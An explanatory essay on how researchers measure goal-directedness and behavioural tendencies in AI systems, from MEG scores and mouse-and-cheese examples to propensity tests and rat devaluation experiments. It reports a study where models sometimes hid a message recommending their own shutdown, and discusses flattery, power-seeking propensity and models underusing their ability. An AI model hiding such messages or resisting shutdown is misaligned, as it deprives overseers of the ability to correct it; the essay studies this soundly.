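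The tester first chooses a decision variable, here the direction the mouse takes, and a target variable, here whether it gets the cheese. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For every possible success rate, the tester works out the policy that achieves that rate and is otherwise as random as possible. For a rate of 70%, this policy finds the cheese 70% of the time on each side. A mouse could also succeed 70% of the time overall by finding the cheese on 90% of trials when it is on the right and 50% when it is on the left, but choosing that policy would assume a preference for the right, which the success rate alone doesn't imply.

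Finally, the tester checks how well each of these policies predicts the real mouse, using the average logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to what the mouse did. The policy with 80% success does best. Its average is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess would give ln 0.5, or −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. When a system makes several decisions, their scores add up:

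MEG = max E[Σ (ln π(D) − ln(1/k))]

Here π(D) is the probability that a least committed policy gives the decision, k is the number of options, E is the average over the system's real behaviour, and the maximum is over all least committed policies.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, and that a system always scores zero for a target it can't affect. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that reaches it 80% of the time, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. To distinguish the two cases, evaluators can put a minus sign on the scores of systems that do worse than chance.

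### The mouse and the walker

Suppose a walker on the same grid goes right on 80% of trials, wherever the cheese is. For the target "ends up on the right", the walker scores 0.19. For the cheese it scores 0, because it reaches the cheese on 80% of trials when the cheese is on the right and 20% when it is on the left, which averages to chance. The mouse scores 0.19 for the cheese and 0 for the right.

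A system with a fixed directional tendency can therefore score as high as one with a goal. The only difference is which target gives the high score, and that difference disappears if the cheese stays in one place.

| Trials with cheese on the right | Mouse, for cheese | Mouse, for the right | Walker, for cheese | Walker, for the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
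| 90% | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

When the cheese is on the right in 90% of trials, the walker scores 0.12 for cheese, although it never responds to the cheese. A tester who saw only that score might reasonably conclude that the walker seeks cheese, though somewhat clumsily.

Saying that the walker has the goal of being on the right leads to exactly the same predictions as saying "it goes right 80% of the time", so on Dennett's view the goal would add nothing. MEG compares the goal only with chance, not with a simpler description of the same behaviour.

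### Comparing a goal with a reaction

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two descriptions of a system that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. One treats it as a device, which picks each move based on its last move and whatever is in the cell ahead, and the other as an agent, which heads for one of the balloons with occasional mistakes. They give the two descriptions equal probability at the start and update these probabilities with Bayes' rule as the system moves.

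The evaluation classified a system that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device, at odds of hundreds of millions to one. It also classified a system that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, at less extreme odds. The rule "turn right at a wall" predicted that system's path better than any of the four goals did, even though an observer might say the system wanted to avoid walls. A system that went straight to the magenta balloon was classified as an agent, at odds of about 900 to 1. Another system took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, but the odds that it was an agent were higher, about 100,000 to 1, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident.

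The method assigned a 92% probability of being a device to a system that moved at random. Neither description predicted the system well, but the method has to divide the probability between them.

We can apply the same formulas to the mouse and the walker. Suppose each makes 100 choices, with the cheese on each side 50 times, and follows its pattern exactly 80% of the time. The device model is a table with one probability for each position of the cheese, and the only candidate goal is cheese. The odds are 5 to 1 that the mouse is an agent and about 37 million to 1 that the walker is a device.

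That result depends on which goals and devices are listed. If "be on the right" is added to the goals, the odds are 2.5 to 1 that the walker is an agent. Bayes' rule slightly favours the goal because it takes only one number to specify, for how reliably the system pursues it, while the table takes two. If a device that ignores the cheese is also added, the odds for the walker return to about even, while the odds that the mouse is an agent are still 5 to 1.

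Orseau and colleagues discuss a thermostat that is also a borderline case. "Heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. They accept that whether it counts as an agent depends on the observer's assumptions, so they call their definition of agency relative. The method also doesn't reveal how a system works. They mention the network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. "It wants to win" describes the network far more briefly than its weights do, even when the network is used without searching through future moves.

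### Small leans and long histories

MEG is very low for a system with a slight directional tendency. A counter that goes up 51% of the time scores 0.0002 per step, about a thousandth of the mouse's score. Yet after a million steps, the counter is practically certain to be above its starting point.

One can reply that MEG adds up over decisions, so a tester who scores the whole history will recover the signal. The counter's total over a million steps is 200. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A total of 200 means that the observed history is typically about 10⁸⁷ times as probable under the biased policy as under the random one. To reach odds of 20 to 1, a tester would need about 16 choices by the mouse, or 15,000 by the counter.

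This reply is correct if the tester measures the right variable. If the utility is the counter's final height, each step up adds the same amount, so the least committed policy goes up with the same probability every time and fits the counter perfectly. A tester who recorded only whether the counter finished on an even number would get a score of zero, because the number is always even after a million steps.

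The recovered signal is also evidence only of a directional tendency. The counter's total is 200 and the mouse's is 0.19 because the counter has a longer history. The counter reaches 0.03% of its maximum possible score, while the mouse reaches 28%. Neither the total nor the percentage depends on whether anything inside the system represents the outcome.

### How much of its ability a model uses

A weak player who tries hard and a strong player who doesn't may get the same result. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability. Their capability-conditioned goal-directedness is

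GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get if it used all its relevant ability. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as it could, even if it did badly.

To estimate R*, the researchers split a task into parts and tested each part separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and every measurement had a random error of about 10%, so a careful model would measure each block several times. The researchers recorded the model's errors when its only job was to estimate a height, then simulated the towers it would build with errors of that size.

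With five blocks to choose from, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.5 cm. Suppose the simulation shows that a model measures well enough to average 17.2 cm, but its actual towers average 16.1 cm. Measured from the 15 cm random average, its score is 1.1/2.2, or 0.5.

In another task, the model divided blocks into two towers of similar height. In a third, it built those towers while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. A combined task included all of this and added noisy measurements. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

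Most models did not use their full ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure them again, and went on to build a poor tower. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers as instructed but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them.

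The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Models did slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter. Developers have since replaced all these models, and the researchers could not evaluate the reasoning models of the time because they often made up the environment's replies. The results are therefore weak evidence of how goal-directed current models are.

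For directional tendencies, the more lasting limitation is that GD scores a model only on the goal in the prompt, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model prefers red blocks. If it favors them only when choosing between blocks of equal height, its towers are just as tall and its score stays at 1. If it chooses red blocks over taller ones, its score falls, but the tester learns only that the model did worse than it could have, not that it prefers red.

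A newer paper, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, reports a preference of this sort in the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, whose task was to reach a goal square in a grid. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it also picked up the key in 17% of them. Three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key, although perhaps half would have done so by chance.

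In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one passed over a key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That would make its tendency to pick up keys a leftover from training rather than a goal of collecting them, but the 67% figure is consistent with either explanation. The researchers also don't report how often the model took the same route when there was no key on it, so part of the 67% may be a preference for the route.

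### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard support their claim that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively by varying an example in which a mouse looks for cheese on a grid. They remove the cheese in one case, replace the mouse with a stone in another, and in a third replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They argue that the definition of goal-directedness is too permissive because random behaviour in such cases is indistinguishable from the best possible behaviour.

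| Case | MEG | Capability-conditioned score |
|---|---|---|
| No cheese | 0 | Undefined (0/0) |
| Stone that can't move | 0 | Undefined (0/0) |
| Black hole, target is where the mouse ends up | 0 | Undefined (0/0) |
| Black hole, target is the mouse's route | Up to 0.69 | Depends on the route that earns the reward |

MEG is zero in the first three rows because the system can't affect the target. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so it doesn't prove that the mouse has no interest in cheese. That is true, but MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none. Testing whether the mouse wants cheese requires a setting where its behaviour can affect whether it gets any.

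The capability-conditioned score does worse, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest it might avoid these problems because it accounts for what a system can do. Random action, the system's actual behaviour and action at full ability all lead to the same result, so the formula divides zero by zero.

The last row supports their broader point that the answer depends on how the tester sets up the problem. So does the problem of granularity, or how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that goes to cheddar might want cheddar, any cheese, anything yellow or a full stomach. If every test uses cheddar, the mouse would behave the same way under each of these goals, so they all get the same score. A tester can separate any two of them with a suitable test, such as offering brie to distinguish wanting cheddar from wanting any cheese, but can't rule out every more specific version of a goal.

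They also add a second mouse. If each mouse's decision depends on the other's, the causal diagram contains a loop, and MEG is defined only for diagrams without loops. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the calculations quickly become too large. A tester could avoid the loop by treating the second mouse's current habits as part of the first mouse's surroundings, but the score might no longer hold once the second mouse adapted.

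Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and the model someone uses to represent it. This is right, but it doesn't make the score arbitrary. Testers who agree on the variables and the surroundings will all calculate 0.19 for the mouse. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people measure it without much difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these scores can be useful in suitable settings when researchers state their assumptions.

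### Why a test can miss a tendency

The most basic reason a MEG score can mislead is that the tester measured the wrong variable. The score can be too low if a system is steering something that nobody recorded. It can also be uselessly high, because any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model against the text it produces. For flattery, a better target might be something the text affects, such as whether users become more confident in a mistaken belief.

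A goal-directedness score also depends on how broadly the tester defines the target. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a simple grid from one square to several. The best policy's score for reaching the area fell, because many other policies would also have reached it. The score stayed high when the tester's algorithm could look for a better-fitting target, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares. A tester who checks only whether a model "influences users" could similarly miss a strong tendency to push them towards one opinion.

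Testers don't have to wait for distant consequences. If a system can affect next year's outcome only through the state of the world next week, its MEG for that state is at least as high as its MEG for the outcome.

Too few trials will hide a small lean even when the tester measures the right variable. A short series of coin flips is usually slightly uneven, so a tester who picks the best-fitting policy after n choices will give a fair coin a score of about 1/(2n) per choice. With 100 choices that is 0.005, or 25 times the true score of a 51% lean. The two scores become equal only at 2,500 choices. Everitt and colleagues ran each task 90 times. Over that many runs, a 51% preference for red over blue would add about one red block to the 45 expected with no preference.

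A fixed test environment causes a different error, shown in the bottom row of the mouse and walker table. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a real case, in which an agent was trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. A test of how well the agent found cheese in the training mazes would have given it a perfect score.

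This agent needed slightly more than a directional tendency, because reaching the corner of an unfamiliar maze takes some route-finding. A tendency to move right explains more of an agent's behavior in CoinRun, a video game where the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) compares a trained agent with a baseline that only moves or jumps to the right. The trained agent did only 3.63% better, perhaps because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. It went straight past coins that were elsewhere.

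A system can also have both a directional tendency and a goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network trained on mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In some new mazes the network went to the corner, and in others it went to the cheese. Someone who tested it in only one maze could have concluded that it had only a tendency to go to the corner, or only the goal of reaching the cheese.

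Moving the target during training can prevent the error as well as reveal it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a CoinRun agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level then found coins anywhere in the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a maze generator with a setting for how often the cheese is in a random place instead of the corner. Changing that setting corresponds roughly to moving between the rows of the mouse and walker table.

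Even unlimited observation of an AI system in one environment may not be enough to predict its behaviour in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a system that chooses between two treatments, one that succeeds in 40% of patients and one that succeeds in 60%.

Even after an observer has recorded every choice and result, two accounts of what the system believes may fit the records equally well. The accounts can still differ about patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. On one account, the system believes B would succeed in 80% of these patients and A in 20%. On the other, it believes A would succeed in 80% and B in 40%. The observer therefore can't tell which treatment the system would choose for these patients.

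Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can sometimes rule out particular choices, mainly when the new conditions were already common in the old environment. Their proof assumes that the system is competent and maximises some utility. Observers could not rely on that assumption for a system that has only habits.

Finally, testing a single model can miss a tendency that belongs to a group. Each trader in Scarf's market would get a high score for pursuing its own utility, but those scores wouldn't show that prices cycle. A marking model with a bias of 3 marks may seem fairer than most human markers until everybody uses it. The companies in Critch's Production Web could all pass a test of whether they do what their boards ask. To find such tendencies, testers have to run many systems together and measure the quantity that the group moves. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend such simulations, partly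 because they don't require anyone to specify the goals.

### Tests of propensity

Some researchers now measure what models tend to do without asking what they want. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, place a model on a scale from about −3 to +3 for a propensity such as risk aversion. More ability is always better, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity, so each test question has a band of suitable values. The probability of a good answer is

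P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

where θ is the model's position on the scale, l and u are the ends of the band, a sets how sharply the curve falls, and A makes it peak at 1. The function σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x).

One question offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is worth the most on average, at $15. Only an extremely reckless model should choose the $500 gamble, but even a mildly cautious one might take the $10, so the band runs from −3 to 1. With an a of 1.65, a model at −1 always answers well, one at 1 does so about half the time, and one at 2 only 17% of the time. The researchers estimate θ by finding the value that best fits a model's answers to about 250 such questions.

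Twelve models were tested with no instruction to lean either way. Llama 3.2 scored 1.28 towards red in choices between red and blue, and −2.79 on risk aversion, which is extremely risk-seeking. DeepSeek's R1-Qwen-32B was almost neutral on colour, at −0.02. We can use these scores without deciding whether Llama wants red things. Adding several propensities to measures of ability improved predictions of which questions models would get right on unfamiliar benchmarks. The gain was small, 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and on familiar benchmarks it was close to zero.

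*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities, including agreeableness, conformity and the need for power, with 8,376 questions in total. Several of these are relevant to values, and the battery might detect a model becoming more agreeable or power-seeking from one version to the next. But the battery is new, and the published check covers the questions rather than any model's propensities. One AI model wrote the questions and another judged each question's band. They agreed exactly on 30.5% of the bands, and to within one level at both ends on 83.2%.

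The names of these measures can also mislead readers. "Need for power" comes from the psychology of human motives, but a high score would show only that a model often chooses the controlling option, whatever the reason.

The UK AI Security Institute studies how a model's tendencies change with its surroundings. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models opportunities for unsanctioned behaviour, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the model down. They avoided the word "misaligned" because it would imply that a difference in values caused the behaviour. Across more than 600,000 samples, they varied six strategic factors, such as a threat to the model or a conflict of goals, and six non-strategic ones, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text.

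Strategic and non-strategic factors predicted the behaviour about equally well, and the balance didn't shift clearly as models became more capable. More capable models tended to respond more to goal conflicts, though individual models varied a lot. A purely strategic or purely habitual system wouldn't produce this mixture, but the researchers say that their division of the factors is a judgement call. For example, they count instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour as non-strategic.

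Misbehaviour was so rare at first that Järviniemi and colleagues had to adjust their scenarios to produce it, and they warn that this can bias the results. If testers adjust a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the testers selected the version with the threat for its unusually high rate of misbehaviour. To reduce this bias, the researchers judged their adjustments on random combinations of factors and models.

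A propensity score gives a model's position at one time, so detecting drift, a change in that position, requires repeating the test with the same questions. Testers could compare successive versions of a model, or the same model at the start and end of a long conversation. Smaller changes take more answers to detect. Testers would need about 39,000 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 51% at the usual 5% significance level. The 250 questions in a single propensity test could reveal Llama's preference for risk, but they are too few to reliably detect a shift of one percentage point.

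## Behavioural tests that separate a tendency from agency

When the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that wants cheese and a walker that tends to go right behave alike. To tell them apart, a tester has to change the situation so that a tendency and a goal would lead to different behaviour. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes such tests to separate systems that only appear to have goals from those that store information about goals. A tester can move the target, block the usual route, make the outcome stop depending on the action, make the outcome worthless, or make it harder or slower to reach.

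### Moving the target and blocking the route

If the tester moves the cheese to the left, the walker still goes right on 80% of trials, while the mouse now goes left on 80%. In twenty trials, the walker goes right about 16 times and the mouse about 4. That is usually enough to tell them apart, because the walker has only a 0.3% chance of going right ten times or fewer.

A device that turns towards the smell of cheese would also follow it to the left. So this test can rule out a fixed lean, but not a reflex that responds to the target's position.

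Now suppose a wall stands between the mouse and the cheese, and the only way around it starts behind the mouse, away from the cheese. The walker and the smell-following device both keep running into the wall. A planner first moves away from the cheese. This step is informative because a system that only tries to get closer at every moment would never take it.

Random movement will also get a system round a wall eventually, so a system's first attempt matters more than whether it succeeds in the end. The detour should be new to the system, because if it has practised both routes, it may have learned each one as a habit.

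### Cutting the link between action and outcome

Psychologists break the link between pressing a lever and getting food by feeding a rat as often when it leaves the lever alone as when it presses. Suppose a press used to bring food 20% of the time and waiting brought none. If food now arrives 20% of the time either way, the rat eats at least as well as before, but pressing gains it nothing. A rat that presses in order to get food should press less, while a rat that presses out of habit should carry on. *Bad habits–good goals?* lists insensitivity to this change as one of two experimental signs of a habit. The other is that the animal keeps responding after the outcome has lost its value.

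Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, base a general definition on a similar idea. They call a system an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to affect the world differently. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The causal diagram has two arrows:

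mouse's choice → mouse's position → whether it gets the cheese

A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, compared with 30% for choosing left.

Kenton and colleagues then add a second layer to the diagram, with a node for each rule behind the first layer: how the mouse decides, how slippery the ice is and where the cheese tends to be. If a change in the ice or the cheese leads the mouse to decide differently, they draw an arrow from the ice or cheese node to the node for the mouse's decision rule. These arrows, which are absent from the walker's diagram, run backwards from the consequences of a choice to the choice itself, and they mark the mouse as an agent.

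Suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time. Going right would then get the cheese only 30% of the time, so a mouse that learned this would start going left. The smell-following device would keep heading for the cheese and sliding away from it. A tester can therefore change what an action does to expose a reflex that would pass a test that only moves the target.

Cutting two more causal links shows what the mouse is trying to get. If its choice stops affecting its position, the mouse has no reason to respond to where the cheese is. It also has no reason to respond to the ice if its position stops affecting whether it gets the cheese, so its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

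The definition excludes accidental successes. A rock of the right size can block a pipe, but it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Orseau and colleagues' method measures how well a goal summarises a system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this method uses only what the system actually does, so it could attribute a goal to such a rock.

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on even if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Similarly, a program trained by reinforcement learning usually isn't an agent once it is finished, because it can no longer adapt, but the training process is.

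Including the training process makes the definition very broad. A flattering chatbot and its training would together count as an agent even if the flattery is a fixed habit, because different rewards would have produced different behaviour. Testing the chatbot itself means leaving training out and checking whether the finished model adapts. A language model can adapt without any change to its weights, because it can read about the new situation or see the results of its earlier actions.

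Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram if every agent always makes the best choice and never changes its choice without a reason. Real systems make mistakes, so testers need many runs. The procedure also can't find a goal if the diagram leaves out both the outcome and every step towards it.

### Making the outcome worthless

The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the best-known version of this test around 1980. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then gives it the food together with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rat avoids that food. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. *Investigating habits* explains that a rat that presses because it expects the food should now press less. A habit set off by the sight of the lever contains no information about the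 food, so it should continue.

The final test must take place without food. If pressing still produced the nauseating food, the food would punish every press and weaken even a habit. *Stimulus control of habits* reports that rats with and without the aversion pressed about equally in the unrewarded test. Once the lever delivered food again, the rats with the aversion pressed less.

Adams found that after moderate training, rats pressed less for food they had come to dislike, but after much longer training they pressed as before. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a long series of studies has replicated this. Bar Or and Klavir (2021), in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, report a similar effect in mice. An action can therefore begin as goal-directed and become a habit, and someone who only counts lever presses would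 not see the change.

A rat might also press less because it feels ill or has lost interest in everything. To check for this, experimenters can teach it to press one lever for pellets and another for sugar water, let it eat or drink its fill of one, and then offer both levers without any reward. *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* scores the result as

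(V − D) / (V + D)

where V is the number of presses for the reward the rat still wants and D is the number for the other. A rat with 60 and 20 presses scores 0.5, and one that presses both levers equally scores 0. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats pressed less for the reward they had just had plenty of, regardless of which drug treatment they had received.

If a rat keeps pressing, the experimenter has to check that it dislikes the food. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that incomplete devaluation makes goal-directed actions look like habits. A second measure can show whether the devaluation worked. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats with the aversion pressed the lever as often as other rats but visited the food tray less, so the aversion had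 worked but did not affect their lever pressing.

Researchers disagree about how reliably practice creates habits. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that in many studies, actions stayed goal-directed even after extensive training. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to create habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* later reported success with a different method. *Bad habits–good goals?* places each response on a continuum between habit and goal-directed control. Testers of AI systems should probably expect a similar continuum, and report how sensitive a behaviour is rather than classify it as one or the other.

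### Raising the cost or lengthening the delay

Suppose a planner will use up to 10 units of effort to reach cheese. If a short route requires 2 units and a long one requires 5, it takes the short route. If a steep ramp raises the effort for the short route to 6, it switches to the long one, and if both routes require more than 10, it stays where it is. The walker goes right on 80% of trials however much effort that requires, for as long as it can move.

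A slowdown alone is poor evidence of agency, because mud also slows a rolling ball. Switching routes is better evidence, particularly if the tester can predict from earlier choices how difficult a route must become before the system switches.

Delaying the consequences of a choice tests how far ahead a system looks. If going right brings a crumb now but locks away the cheese later, a system that responds only to immediate results will still go right. A system that fails the test by going right may still have a goal but give little weight to later results. Passing doesn't prove that a system has a goal either, because the Q-learning programs that Krueger and colleagues tested often gave up an immediate gain for a later one, although they placed no weight on future rewards.

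### Predictions for six systems

The chatbot in this table has only a fixed habit of praising its users. A chatbot that sought their approval should behave more like the planner.

| System | Move the target | Block the usual route | Cut the link between action and outcome | Make the outcome worthless | Raise the cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased walker | Keeps its lean | Runs into the wall | Keeps its lean | Keeps its lean | Keeps its lean, perhaps more slowly |
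| Ball in a valley | Rolls to the new low point if the slope leads there | Stops | No clear test | Nothing to devalue | Slows down or sticks |
| Thermostat | Follows the new setting | Keeps calling for heat | Keeps switching the heater on | Heats an empty house | No change |
| Market | Settles at a new price | Queues or side payments appear | Buyers stop paying | Buying stops | Trade falls |
| Flattering chatbot | Praises users who dislike praise | Finds other words of praise | Keeps praising | Keeps praising | Keeps praising |
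| Planner | Goes to the new place | Takes a new detour | Stops trying | Stops trying | Changes route or gives up |

The market is a problem for these tests because it passes all of them, as its response to a price cap suggested. Its buyers and sellers have goals, and the tests detect those goals without showing whether the market has one too. A better test would introduce an incentive that applies only to the market as a whole. Suppose the town announces that it will close the bread market next year unless the price falls below $4. A market-level agent would lower the price to survive, but bakers who are each too small to affect the price would have no reason to charge less.

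The chatbot's new words of praise could also mislead a tester. Suppose it describes an essay as "brilliant" with probability 0.5, "great" with 0.3 and "flawed" with 0.2. If the tester forbids "brilliant" and the other probabilities keep their proportions, the chatbot will write "great" 60% of the time. "Great" becomes more common only because the ban removed another option, but the tester could think the chatbot had found a way round the ban.

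The ball and the thermostat both pass the first test because they are retargetable to some degree, but the thermostat fails all the others. Planners can also fail. A planner that had promised to deliver a parcel might continue after the parcel had lost its value, because its goal was to keep the promise. Devaluation works on rats because the nausea changes what the rat itself wants. For an AI system, the tester first needs a good guess about which outcome the system values, and why.

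### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues applied several of these changes to GPT-OSS-20B. The model saw a text map of a grid and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. The 300 random grids were between 7 and 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model made ten attempts at each grid, with a limit of 1.5 times the number of steps in the shortest route.

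In a test set of 300 runs, every move in the open grids was on a shortest route, compared with 66.6% of moves in the densest mazes. The share also fell as the grids got larger, from 97.3% in the smallest to 78.7% in the largest. A poor result can reflect a lack of ability rather than of a goal. When the researchers hid part of the map, both GPT-OSS-20B and the larger GPT-5.1-Thinking walked into dead ends they had already seen, so the researchers excluded such grids.

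The researchers then rotated each grid by 90 degrees, reflected it, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy or how often the model reached the goal (p-values between 0.18 and 0.95).

The reflection test is weaker evidence against a directional lean than it appears. In random grids, the goal is probably on the left about as often as on the right. Reflecting the grids would help a right-leaning model on some and hurt it on others, so the average difference would be close to zero. The open grids are stronger evidence because the goal's position varied, and a model with a strong lean could not have made only optimal moves when the goal was on the other side.

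A third set of grids contained keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The prompt had told the model to get the key first if a door blocked its path, so the detour is not clear evidence of planning.

The model picked up the useless key in 17% of the runs without a door. Some of these pickups may have happened while it was following a shortest route, because stepping on the key's square picks it up automatically. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model was drawn to the key because keys are associated with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys open doors even when the grid had no door. Psychologists call this kind of cue, which reveals what an experimenter expects, a "demand characteristic". Removing the explanation from the prompt, or labelling the same square as a leaf,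 would help to separate these two possible causes.

The 67.3% pickup rate in the two-path grids has no baseline, because the researchers list the figure for the same grids without the key as "N/A". If the model had no preference between the routes without the key, 67.3% of about 100 runs would be clear evidence of attraction to the key. But if it already took the route where the key would be in roughly 54% of runs or more, 100 pairs would be too few to separate the key's effect from chance.

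The other comparisons don't supply the missing base rate. Runs with and without the key shared 65.6% of their squares on average, but two runs without a key would also differ, and the researchers don't report by how much. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The key experiments resemble a devaluation test, since removing the door makes the key worthless. The model still tends to pick up the key, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing its lever after the food has been devalued. It seems to do so often when getting the key requires no detour and rarely when the key may be off the route. A habit and a weak goal would both fit that pattern.

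### What probes recovered

The same researchers looked inside the model for a map of the grid. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to identify what was in each square from the model's internal activity. It was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% at best. On the grids where it reached 75.7%, a simpler linear probe was right 39.1% of the time.

The probe's map usually showed the goal and the model's position, but it blurred them into neighbouring squares. Even in the largest grids, its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the true position. Walls were less clear than goals and positions. The map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had written out its reasoning.

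Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves from its activity at a single point. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guesses. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Beating random guesses is a low standard, because a probe that detected only the rough direction of the goal would also do so.

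The decoded maps may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. But a wrong move will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by chance, and the researchers give no figure for how often. Overall, more moves were optimal in the real grids (86.9%) than on the decoded maps (82.5%), so the real grids predicted the model's behaviour better.

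A probe can recover information that the model never uses. The prompt contains the goal's position, so a good enough probe could find it from the prompt alone. One probe also did much better than the other, so it is unclear how much of the map the better probe computed rather than read from the model.

To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can change it and see whether the next move changes. Arghal and colleagues used activation patching to copy in activity from a run where the goal or the model was elsewhere. Copying it at one layer of the network changed the move in none of 456 attempts. Copying it at all layers at once always changed the move, whether at the text of the grid or at the last point before the answer. But replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to giving it a different grid, and replacing everything just before the answer is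 close to replacing the answer. Neither result shows that a stored map guides the model's choices, and Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established this causal link.

### Why passing the tests is not conclusive

A system acting only from habit can pass every test that resembles its training. If each of the five interventions is either on or off, there are only 32 combinations, and a system could learn a separate response to each. With twenty on/off features, there are more than a million. Testing unfamiliar combinations is therefore more informative than repeating a standard test, but only until those combinations appear in training data.

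Language models have also been trained on many descriptions of how people with goals react to setbacks. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) examines a similar problem in studies that call models anxious or addicted. A model may give anxious answers after a story about an ambush because anxious answers usually follow such stories. None of the 43 audited studies ruled out this explanation. Likewise, a chatbot told that approval no longer matters might stop flattering because that is how such a story continues.

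Schulz and Scheuber suggest asking independent models to forecast an experiment's result. If the models predict it, the experiment can't distinguish a real state from a continuation of text. Schulz and Scheuber also separate changes an experimenter describes from changes a system encounters through the results of its own actions. Making a tool stop working is therefore a better test than telling the system that it has stopped.

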